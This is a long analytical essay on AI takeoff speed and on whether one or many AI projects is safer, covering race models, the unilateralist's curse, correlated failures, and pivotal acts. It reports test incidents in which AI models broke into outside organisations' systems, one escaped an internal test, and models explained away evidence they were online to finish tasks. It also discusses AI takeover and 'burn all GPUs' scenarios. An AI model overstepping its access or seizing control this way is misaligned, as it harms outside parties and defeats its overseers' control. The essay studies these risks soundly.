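The experiment always gave each player one rival, and a player's setback harmed only that player. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a version with two to five language models as players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. But the models often lost track of the game state or miscalculated payoffs, so the results are poor evidence about companies in either direction.

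### Catching companies while they are small

One argument does favor speed. Addison (2021) thought that a slow takeoff would make it harder to get leading labs to care about safety, because they would have ever stronger financial reasons to ignore it. The argument appears in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, a forum discussion that Addison started after becoming less convinced that takeoff would be fast and leave one project in control. (A multipolar world has several powerful projects and none in charge.)

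Suppose a safe AI system costs 10% more to design than an unsafe one. Addison expected people to be able to persuade a few labs that were "not yet ruthlessly optimized" to pay the extra. A trillion-dollar company would give up 10% of its budget only under heavy public pressure, since its bosses would have risen to their positions by protecting such sums. A fast takeoff would happen before the labs became companies like that.

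A commenter named Mauricio questioned this, replying that a slow takeoff would at worst leave companies with almost no economic or regulatory reason to take safety seriously, and that a fast takeoff would too. Companies also have their own reasons to care, such as wanting to make safe products and hire talented people who worry about safety. A slow takeoff also makes it more likely that small and medium-sized accidents will happen early enough to frighten customers and regulators.

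Mauricio then tried to supply the missing step. He suggested that a slow takeoff might give shareholders time to see how much money is at stake and appoint executives who will pursue it, or that competition might favour companies that already have such executives. But he noted that shareholders might also become so rich that extra profit mattered less to them, or see clearer evidence of the risks. One developer might also use the time to build a large lead well before AGI, which would weaken competition. Addison found all of this reasonable and did not press the original claim.

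Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, used the term alignment tax for the extra time, money and computing power needed to make an AI do a task safely. Many competing companies might all accept a tax of 1%, but few will accept one of a hundred times the computing power plus three years of testing. Byrnes thought there was at least "a prayer of a chance" that in a fast takeoff with one leader, careful developers would be far enough ahead to accept a high tax and still win. That depends on how long their lead is, though, and recent leads at the frontier have been far shorter than three years.

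Small labs may be easier to persuade, but that supports a fast takeoff only while they are small. The legal and policy site Lawfare now describes the leading developers as private companies with multibillion-dollar valuations and ever-growing pay packages, whose sincere commitments can give way under commercial pressure. The argument also conflicts with the most explicit endorsement of a fast takeoff, which favoured a takeoff after a long wait. If AI companies earn money throughout that wait, they will be large and profit-driven by the time it ends.

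### Competition that rewards safety

Some safety work also makes the product better, whereas the argument so far has treated it only as something that slows a developer down. Anthropic has popularised the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer makes safety a selling point and its competitors have to match it. In *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. His example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to elicit deception, sabotage and other misaligned behaviour.

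The effect is strongest for failures that customers can see. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that users found untrustworthy. Neither company wanted the problem, and once one found a fix, the other would be under pressure to find one quickly. Refusing a customer can also help a company. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's app download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that how far customers reward safety depends on what a company sells and to whom.

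Competition is less effective at preventing rare catastrophes, because customers get no chance to notice a problem and complain beforehand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that this investment is hard to separate from improving product quality. But it argues that frontier companies neglect the research needed to understand catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A misaligned AI that behaves well until it is powerful would be one of these neglected risks, since it would look like a good product to customers.

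A race to the top also doesn't bind every company. According to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Anthropic often cites its safety framework as an example that others followed, but Meta didn't publish its own until 17 months later. Imitation can also weaken safety standards. Some company policies allow a developer to judge its model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the Centre for the Governance of AI warns that a single defector could then lead many companies to lower their protections at once, or that standards could slip in small, unnoticed steps.

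Competition can even make developers too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between deploying an AI now and testing it privately first. If the advantage of being first is large and the two systems are likely to share the same flaws, both may deploy too early. But if private tests are not very informative, each firm may wait for the other to deploy and show whether the technology is safe. This waiting depends on a failure being survivable, since the firms in the model can withdraw an unsafe system after one period.

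Choi and colleagues also consider a firm with no competitor, which does not automatically do what is best for society. It pays for only part of the harm from an unsafe system and collects only part of the benefit from a safe one. Its timing is right only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to its own liability equals the ratio of the benefit it doesn't collect to its profit. The lone team in the race model is perfectly careful partly because it bears all the harm from a disaster itself.

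The good effects of competition all take time. Customers have to notice a fault, a company has to fix it, and competitors have to see that the fix sells. A firm that waits to learn from another's deployment needs months to watch it. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would leave little time for any of this, but a developer that heard of a close rival could still cancel a safety test the same day.

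## Fewer projects and the chance of one fatal failure

The third premise doesn't need a race. Suppose that every project capable of building a dangerous AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. If n projects try, and their failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each project has a probability p = 5% of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 5% with one project, 23% with five and 40% with ten, even if all the developers are equally careful. When p is small, the total risk is roughly p times the number of projects, so going from five projects to one helps about as much as cutting the risk from each of the five to a fifth.

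### Risk that accumulates

*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) applies this reasoning over time. If each AI project carries some existential risk (a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) from a fast takeoff, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until the period of risk ends. At 5% per project, each project multiplies the chance of survival by 0.95, so it falls below half after the fourteenth. That takes 14 years at one such project a year, and less than three years at five.

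Having fewer projects slows this decay but doesn't stop it. One attempt a year for 50 years would leave about an 8% chance of survival. Dewey therefore looked for ways to end the period of risk, such as a project that uses powerful AI to do so. A project that leads the others but doesn't end that period only postpones their attempts.

What counts as an attempt also matters. Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, warned that an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses of a powerful AI. If the risk comes from uses, one project that takes twenty dangerous steps is as risky as twenty projects that take one each. Merging ten labs then reduces the risk only if the merged lab takes fewer dangerous steps than the ten would have separately. It probably would, because it wouldn't have to repeat the same work ten times, but it would also have all ten labs' chips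 to run experiments on.

### Drawing from an urn

In an online reply to an essay on centralising AI development, a reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned AIs and some are misaligned. Better alignment research raises the share of aligned balls, and each additional project is another draw.

A race would worsen the mix and lead to more draws, but the commenter's argument doesn't depend on a race. More projects also give thieves more targets. The commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If a spy had a 50% chance of stealing a single central project's model, the chance might fall to 33% for each of three separate projects, because the spy would have to divide the effort. But the spy's chance of stealing at least one model would rise to 70%.

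The urn argument depends on a bad draw doing more harm than a good draw can undo. The commenter thought this was true because people are easy to kill or threaten, and an attacker with the same resources as the defenders would probably win. If one project drew an aligned AI and another drew a misaligned one three months later, the commenter didn't expect the head start to help much. This conflicts with the fourth premise, that an aligned leader can stop later failures, unless the leader uses its AI to prevent later draws, for example by controlling who gets advanced chips. The commenter made the same point, and noted that most of the defences likely to work amount to central control over AI development.

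The commenter proposed a slow, controlled process in which one project would inspect each ball carefully, put any aligned AI to work on alignment research, and draw again only when it was confident about the mix. A fast takeoff would leave little time for these steps.

### The most optimistic developer

Developers also have to judge whether a system is safe enough to launch, and some will judge wrongly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model groups in which any member can act alone. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, but nobody is sure whether the action would do good or harm. Each member independently estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates the value enough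 to take a harmful action.

Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. An agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one if the error is larger than −V. This happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents makes the mistake with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. This is the same formula as for repeated risk, but p is now the chance of a misjudgement.

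Bostrom and colleagues worked through a case in which V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the action is launching an AI system that would do more harm than good, the results are:

| Who can decide to launch | Chance of a harmful launch |
|---|---|
| One developer | 16% |
| Any one of four developers | 50% |
| Any one of five developers | 58% |
| A majority of five developers | 3% |

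One developer is much safer than five that each act alone, but five that vote are safer still, because the other four can overrule the most optimistic one. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for joint decisions than for a single project. Bostrom and colleagues also considered a rule under which the tallest member of the group decides. This removes the group's bias towards action, since tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else, but it doesn't protect against that person's own mistakes. A single project has the same weakness. It may also be biased towards action if it took the lead because it was more confident than the others that going ahead was safe.

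A vote works only if the losers accept the result. American microbiologists accepted a similar restraint in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. National laws can enforce such restraint within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem remains between countries, because the government most optimistic about the work is the most likely to permit it.

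*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* (a reply to informal versions of the argument) argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents, when rational agents would allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues had also made this point. An agent who knows about the curse can ask how good the action is likely to be if everybody else has decided against it, and so demand a higher estimate before acting. In their example, where the true value also varies randomly around zero, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. But they doubted that real people could do this calculation. An AI developer may also set the bar too low because it expects somebody else to launch anyway and sees little point in holding back, as in Tan's model of two rivals.

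Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises a concession in the original paper. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But humanity survived every mistake in that history, so it is a poor guide to an action that might kill everyone.

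### Failures with a common cause

The repeated-risk formula assumes that projects fail independently. If they all train their systems similarly, a flaw in one system is probably in the others too, and the number of projects matters less. The table keeps each project's risk at 5% and varies how much of that risk comes from a flaw that would make all of them fail.

| Source of the 5% risk | One project | Five projects | Ten projects |
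|---|---|---|---|
| Each project's own mistakes | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| Half a shared flaw, half its own mistakes | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| A shared flaw only | 5% | 5% | 5% |

There are reasons to expect projects to share much of their risk of failure. A 2020 forum post introduced the idea of a homogeneous takeoff, in which deployed AI systems are all much alike, especially in how aligned they are. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would license a copy of the first one. Those that insisted on building their own would probably follow the recipe that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would then use these systems to help build the next ones, which would inherit their alignment or misalignment.

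On this view, the alignment of the first advanced system matters a great deal, even if the takeoff is slow and many companies take part. The post also discounted the danger from small, reckless developers, because by the time they could match the first advanced AI, the leading systems would be so far ahead that theirs would probably not threaten humanity. If so, the repeated-risk formula should exclude most of the projects it now counts.

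A commenter replied that systems with the same algorithms may still differ in their fine-tuning, the extra training that fits a model to particular tasks, and that alignment might depend heavily on this. The post's author thought fine-tuning would matter less once a system was general enough to do every task, because it would then only direct the system to the right task. They did not resolve the disagreement, and the question remains even with a single project, since one developer can build many different systems.

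Several disclosures in 2026 showed how one fault can affect more than one developer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations while being tested for hacking ability. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests, which the contractor Irregular had built, left them connected.

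A week later, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside service during a test. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* reports that Meta also attributed the break-in to a mistake by Irregular, and that OpenAI had disclosed a case involving the same contractor. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reports that Irregular called the cases at the three companies "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients.

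These breaches were far from catastrophic and don't help estimate p, but they show why three failures at three developers may be much weaker evidence than three independent failures. Merging the companies wouldn't have removed the fault if the merged company had hired the same contractor. But not every breach that summer had this cause. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against confusing the contractor's mistake with OpenAI's separate July incident, in which its models escaped from an internal test.

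The fault in the tests also explained only part of what happened. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it revised that view in September after finding a fourth incident, from January, and looking more closely at the first three. It concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. Its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

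The same assessment gives some evidence against complete homogeneity. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how far the results would apply to real systems. Still, if one company's models can differ this much within a few months, rival companies' models may differ at least as much.

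### Whether one failure is enough

The urn argument assumes that the worst project determines what happens to everyone. One critic argued that a single good project might save the rest, either by finding a way to align powerful AI and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power. The critic would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

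Whether one project is safer than several depends on whether a good outcome requires every project to succeed or just one. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 40% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that all five do is 1%. A single project has a 40% chance in either case.

The commenter who proposed the urn agreed that a shared solution would probably help, and gave it a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. But sharing it would give valuable secrets to competitors, and the commenter had seen little sign that companies would do that. The critic thought one good project would outweigh the bad ones for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. A later commenter on the critic's side thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

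Extending the formula shows why two projects might be a reasonable number. The extension assumes that nobody can contain a lone project's failure, but when there are several projects, the others contain some fraction of each one's failures. At p = 5%, two projects are as safe as one if they contain about half of these failures, while five would have to contain about 80% and ten about 90%. So the first rival can be worth having even if it is a mediocre defender, but a large number of projects would have to be very good at defence to make up for the extra attempts.

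Containment also depends on the defenders' own AI working. If every project has the same hidden flaw, the extra projects add no defenders. In a fast takeoff, a misaligned system with a lead of a few weeks may also be far more capable than everything the defenders have, so they are less likely to contain it. This makes the case for fewer projects stronger than in a slow takeoff, but the speed may also make the lone project more likely to fail.

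Other projects can also help before anything goes badly wrong. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the July incident. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. A lone developer would have had no competitor's disclosure to prompt such a review.

### One hurried project or five careful ones

The number of projects matters less than it seems if it also changes how careful each one is. A hurried project with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe is more dangerous than five careful projects at 5% each, which together come to 23%. If having no rivals makes the lone project more careful, as in the second premise, the risk falls both because there are fewer projects and because the remaining one is safer. But if a fast takeoff leaves it no time for tests that the five would have run, skipping those tests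 raises the risk while having fewer projects lowers it.

If failures are independent, a single project is safer than five careful ones as long as its own risk is less than about 4.5 times each of theirs, and safer than ten if its risk is less than about eight times each of theirs. Nobody has measured how much a fast takeoff would raise a single project's risk, so it isn't clear whether these margins are wide enough. They also shrink when the other projects' failures are correlated. If half of each project's 5% risk comes from a shared flaw, one project is safer than five only if its own risk stays below about 14%, less than three times each of theirs.

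## Can an aligned leader prevent later failures?

The fourth premise requires a leader with an aligned AI to prevent later projects from failing catastrophically. The leader would have to find every project that could build a dangerous AI, including secret ones and ones in hostile countries. It would then have to stop each project in time or make its failure harmless, and continue doing this for as long as such projects are possible.

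*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage more specifically as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. A company that could outsell and outhack every rival would still lack this advantage if a rival could move its chips to a country that refuses inspections.

The leader may also have very little time. Suppose it is seven weeks ahead and uses five of them to make sure its system is aligned. That leaves only two weeks to stop others from building unaligned systems, so the more careful the leader is with its own system, the less time it has to stop them. A fast takeoff makes the leader's AI far stronger than its rivals' during those two weeks, but it doesn't speed up legislation or weapons inspections.

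### Four ways to end the danger

Dewey was at first pessimistic about finding ways to end the period of risk. In his 2014 talk, he said that a complete solution was probably too hard to plan and carry out because nobody knew enough. He suggested gradually making future people better informed about the risk, better coordinated and more knowledgeable about safety.

A year later, Dewey named four classes of strategy that could plausibly work. He thought an effective strategy would have to survive government involvement, such as nationalisation or regulation. It would have to allow for the extra difficulty of controlling a powerful AI on top of building one, and for the many projects that would be unable or unwilling to pay for that. The four differ in how far ahead anybody has to be:

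| Strategy | Who or what ends the danger | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination | Governments that agree to restrict dangerous projects | None |
| Sovereign AI | An AI that acts on its own authority | Large |
| AI-empowered project | People who use a powerful AI as a tool | Large |
| Another decisive technological advantage | People with some other powerful technology | Large, but in that technology |

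Governments could restrict dangerous projects before anyone has an aligned AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports such a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. An aligned leader might make it easier for countries to agree on these restrictions, for instance by building tools that let them check on each other without revealing secrets.

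Bostrom calls an AI a sovereign if it has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Such an AI would have to overcome anyone who opposed it, so it would need a large lead in ability when it acted. Its makers would also have to trust its values, not just its obedience, because they may be unable to overrule it later.

In an AI-empowered project, people stay in charge and the AI only has to follow instructions, which is probably easier to achieve. But the project's lead has to last long enough for its managers, and perhaps a government, to agree on what to do.

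Some other technology could give its holders the same power, and they wouldn't need an aligned AI first if people developed it without AI. But if the leader's AI designed it, the strategy is hard to distinguish from an AI-empowered project. A fast takeoff under one leader therefore helps mainly with a sovereign AI or an AI-empowered project, and both require the leader's AI to be aligned already.

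Any of the four could produce a singleton if whoever ended the danger kept enough power to prevent its return. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists one route to a singleton among its remedies for competition between AI developers, which is to put all transformative AI development into a single global project, run as a heavily regulated monopoly or an international consortium. It warns that this remedy might be worse than the competition because it concentrates power.

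### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the term *pivotal act* for an action that settles the matter favourably or greatly improves the odds. The page *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This definition is deliberately strict, and curing cancer doesn't meet it. A cure would do enormous good, but researchers would go on building more powerful AI just as before.

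In one of Arbital's examples, operators have an AI that can build nanotechnology but has strict limits on modelling human minds. They instruct it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, then use the device to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would get about 190 years of work done each week, so a two-week lead would give them nearly four centuries to work on alignment, though they might still fail. This is one of the few proposals in which a leader's advantage gives researchers much more time for the technical problem, but it requires an AI that is already safe enough to build the scanner.

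*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticises people who stretch the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. But Arbital counts preventing all hostile superintelligences as a potential pivotal act, even if the prevention is only temporary. A delay can therefore qualify, but only if it changes the likely outcome.

An AI that its makers limit to one such act might be much safer than one that can act freely. But it is hard to find an act that suits a limited AI, because most acts that would make enough difference seem to require general intelligence. Arbital gives Google Maps as an example of a program that is perfectly safe but useless for this purpose.

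Yudkowsky became convinced that no easy act would prevent an AI catastrophe. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* sets a lower bar than perfect human values. The AI only has to carry out a single superhuman engineering task without being almost certain to kill everyone, and he thought current techniques were not on course to deliver even that. He argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later, because people could already do the task if it needed no dangerous abilities. His example of a sufficient act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. He thought an AI that improved public debate would be welcome but not enough, because another lab could still destroy the world six months later.

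If people can't do something today, it doesn't necessarily follow that only a dangerous AI could do it. People leave many tasks undone only because skilled labour is scarce. Millions of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could repair insecure software on a scale that nobody can afford now. But such a workforce might itself be unsafe.

### Containment by several careful developers

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, divides developers into cautious and incautious ones. He hopes that the cautious ones together always have enough power to contain the rest, rather than relying on one decisive act. Cautious developers could publish effective safety techniques while keeping their models' weights secret. They could also show other developers convincing evidence of danger, since a company that believes its own system might be misaligned has a reason to slow down.

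Monitoring might begin with companies promising not to build systems that fail certain safety tests. New companies would face some pressure to do the same, and governments could later turn the promise into regulation and treaties. They could also look for projects that use huge amounts of computing power and have said nothing about their safety practices. Karnofsky mentions several ways to deter or stop a dangerous project, ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberattacks and even military force.

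Safe AI systems would help with defence. If they had already found and fixed most security holes, a misaligned AI of similar ability would have fewer to exploit. It would also have to compete with the safe systems for money and allies.

Karnofsky still expected this to be hard. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than an unsafe one, many developers might not make the extra effort. He also thought each developer would be tempted to believe its own systems were safer than everyone else's and to deploy them for that reason.

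Preventing later failures doesn't require a single project, since three careful companies could do it together. But the careful projects would have to stay stronger than the careless ones, which is less certain in a fast takeoff. Even if a careful project is ahead and its AI writes excellent defences, hospitals and power companies still have to install them before the next project catches up.

### Sarma's case for a hard takeoff

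A fast takeoff has one advantage if the first systems are aligned. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) defines a hard takeoff as one in which AI goes from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A soft takeoff may take many months or years. Takeoff speed describes how quickly the AI systems become more intelligent, not how quickly the world changes. Sarma argues that people picture a hard takeoff as violent because the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes them think of a physical explosion.

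Sarma argues that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one if the system is designed with the right values and stable goals. A more intelligent system would have more information, insight and practical skill, so it would make changes more precisely and thoughtfully than a weaker one.

To stop a rival project, an aligned AI only slightly better than human experts might have to break into the rival's computers or help a government threaten it. A far more capable one might find terms that the rival would happily accept. Sarma makes the related point that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two. An AI that could create great wealth would have more to offer anyone it asked to stop.

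Sarma acknowledges that a soft takeoff may give people opportunities to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. But Sarma's conclusion assumes that those systems are designed correctly, which removes the main reason for wanting more time. The conclusion therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether to hope for a fast or a soft takeoff before they know whether the first systems are sound.

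The argument also depends on the systems having good values, not merely being obedient. Sarma's claim supports speed if the systems are aligned, but it doesn't support concentration, since the note allows for a collection of AI systems and so doesn't require a single leader.

### The alignment that the argument assumes

The fourth premise takes the first alignment for granted, and a little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let a be the chance that the leader's first powerful system is aligned, and c the chance that the leader can then stop later failures. Let r be the chance that humanity survives later projects anyway if the leader can't stop them. If a misaligned first system is always fatal, the chance of survival is

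a × (c + (1 − c) × r)

If an aligned leader is certain to prevent later failures, c is 1 and the chance of survival equals a, the chance that the first system is aligned. If a is 30%, no amount of power to stop later projects will raise the chance of survival above 30%.

Defenders can reply that success would at least be worth more, because nobody would have to repeat it. A leader might also work in stages, as with the uploaded researchers, by first aligning a limited system well enough for one task and then using the time gained to work on the harder problem of aligning a sovereign AI.

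But a and c may pull against each other. If Yudkowsky is right that only a dangerously powerful AI could stop all the others, then a leader that wants more power to stop them has to align a more difficult system. Suppose a weaker system has an 80% chance of being aligned and a 30% chance of then stopping later failures, while for a stronger one the figures are 50% and 90%. (These are invented numbers.) The chance of survival comes to:

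| System the leader builds | If r is 20% | If r is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 35% | 58% |
| Stronger | 46% | 48% |

The stronger system is the better choice only if r, the chance of getting through without a pivotal act, is below about 41%. The disagreement over pivotal acts is therefore partly about r. Yudkowsky thinks r is very low. Karnofsky's estimate appears to be higher. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity remained reckless. That figure isn't an estimate of r, because it also covers the possibility that the first powerful systems are misaligned.

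### An aligned AI that leaves other projects alone

An aligned AI might also let people build an unaligned one. A 2020 forum post on takeoff speeds describes a benevolent AI that respects human values such as independence and scientific curiosity. It might not stop people from building an unaligned AI, because that would interfere with their freedom. People might also corrupt a benevolent AI by tampering with its goals. The writer thought a slow takeoff was more likely to produce several such AIs, so each new project could go wrong.

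The objection applies mainly to a sovereign AI, which decides for itself what its values require. If alignment means doing what the developers intend, they could tell the AI to block other projects, if they were willing to. One commenter in a later discussion expected that AI companies would not give that order, because it would be risky and probably illegal, and they would consider it none of their business.

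Even so, the 2020 post predicted that humanity would be better off than if an unaligned AI had come first, because a benevolent AI could bargain with later unaligned ones or defend people against them. It cited a contrast between MIRI's and Christiano's ideas of success. MIRI wanted to guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned AI. Christiano wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. An AI that defends people without stopping others from building unaligned AI could meet Christiano's standard but not MIRI's.

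### The effects of planning a pivotal act

The researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a plan to shut down every other project may do harm long before anyone can carry it out. A lab with such a plan has to hire people willing to sabotage or threaten other companies, and it will struggle to keep them trusting one another as it grows. Its managers might fear that an employee would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against them. Other labs would expect an attack, so they would hurry to finish first. If the lab did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

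This objection is that the fourth premise conflicts with the second. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risk when they would hate to see a rival win. A rival's announcement that it will destroy everyone else's hardware would give them good reason to feel that way. A project with a very large lead might be able to ignore the danger, but in the years before the takeoff, when nobody has such a lead, the plan would make every project less careful.

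Critch also thought the usual argument for a pivotal act skips a step. He agreed that if the world lets other projects continue after the first group builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. But he didn't think it follows that the first group has to stop them by force, because before it reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch even supported building equipment that could disable computers in an emergency, as long as AI developers weren't the ones planning it.

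In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) called the alternative a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system" consisting of much better internet security and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down equipment running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Several states and companies could reach the same outcome by each building part of it in their own territory, and nobody would have to change the whole world at once. Critch thought this was safer and more practical than leaving everything to one lab, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

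Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how drastic any adequate measure would be. Other readers argued that a system that recognises rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a clever enough AI could probably hack it. They added that a false alarm might lead someone to fire a weapon at a harmless data centre, possibly in another country.

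These replies show that sharing the job would still involve coercion, because a treaty would also need monitoring and force behind it. But the replies don't answer Critch's objection to planning it in secret inside one company. Countries that had helped write the treaty would at least know what to expect, and their developers would have less reason to race.

### Many owners of self-improving AI

If nobody stops other projects, many parties may end up with powerful AI, which could be fatal even if every system is aligned. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because that is easier than giving them good values and because people in charge of AI projects like power. He doubts that these leaders will perform a pivotal act to stop other projects. More and more groups would then have an AI that can improve itself, until someone orders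 one to hide, build factories underground, improve itself and take over.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Everyone would do better if all held back, but whoever attacks first probably wins, and the number of players keeps growing. Defence may not help if the attacker can prepare in secret for months and choose when to attack. By the repeated-risk calculation, if each of nine parties had a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of 50 years without an attack would be about 1%.

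Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used them to destroy its rivals. Herd accepts the comparison and thinks humanity could survive for a while if only a handful of governments controlled such AIs. Some readers thought he exaggerated the advantage of attacking. One thought biotechnology came closest to his picture and doubted that other fields resembled it. Another pointed out that every party would have a superhuman AI adviser, which would presumably warn it that treating the situation as winner-takes-all would end in disaster.

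Another reader saw a contradiction, arguing that if the first to attack wins, a successful attack is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. Herd answered that a pivotal act could be possible and still be very hard. In a slow takeoff, he said, the leader's AI would have to sabotage its rivals through their software, because it couldn't melt their chips with tiny robots. It would then have to watch for new projects everywhere, and this plan might fail or start a nuclear war. He thought a pivotal act under these conditions was likely to be bloody, so people would delay it until it would be even bloodier.

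This supports a fast takeoff more than Sarma's abstract argument does. A leader with an overwhelming advantage might be able to stop everyone else with little or no violence, while one that is slightly ahead might have to start a war to do it. But the argument still depends on the leader's AI being aligned and the leader being willing to act. Herd hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would see the danger, agree on a worldwide moratorium that their AI would help enforce, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

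### MIRI's change of course

MIRI, where much of this thinking began, no longer recommends trying to build an aligned AI that would stop other AIs. It originally hoped for something close to a sovereign AI. Sarma describes Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out how people's values would develop, resolve their disagreements and pursue what humanity collectively wants.

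A later, less ambitious idea was to build a limited AI that performs one pivotal act, meant to end the immediate danger and give humanity time to settle the larger questions. In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought that someone had to do this for humanity to survive, though he did not expect anyone to manage it. His reason was that many groups would have AGI within a few months or years of the first.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superintelligence. According to a critic's review, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, one of the book's central arguments is that an AI could turn out in a vast number of ways, nearly all of them incompatible with human survival, so people should expect a bad result. This argument applies even to a project with a large lead or a good safety record.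 MIRI's governance researchers now favour building the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, followed by an internationally coordinated halt. They prefer this to a national project in which the United States races for unilateral control.

The critic thought the book far too confident. In one of the review's hopeful scenarios, developers create AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, then direct them to solve the rest of the alignment problem. This resembles Arbital's scenario of uploaded researchers, with AI agents in place of copied brains. MIRI once hoped for something similar, so the disagreement is largely about whether current methods can produce the first trustworthy system.

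Yudkowsky and Soares no longer expect that any project, however far ahead, could align the first superintelligence in time, but they still expect that superintelligence to decide what happens to everyone. MIRI's change of course is therefore not evidence that an aligned leader could not stop later failures.

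## What a fast takeoff costs in chances to correct mistakes

The main objection to a fast takeoff is that it leaves too little time to correct mistakes. Even a leader with no rivals has to align its own first powerful system, and people rarely get anything that complicated right at the first attempt. Engineers build a version, watch it fail, work out why, fix it and test again. A developer can correct a mistake only if it shows up in a system too weak to do fatal damage, and only if the fix is ready before a much stronger system replaces that one. In a takeoff lasting weeks, a serious flaw may first show up in a system that nobody can switch off.

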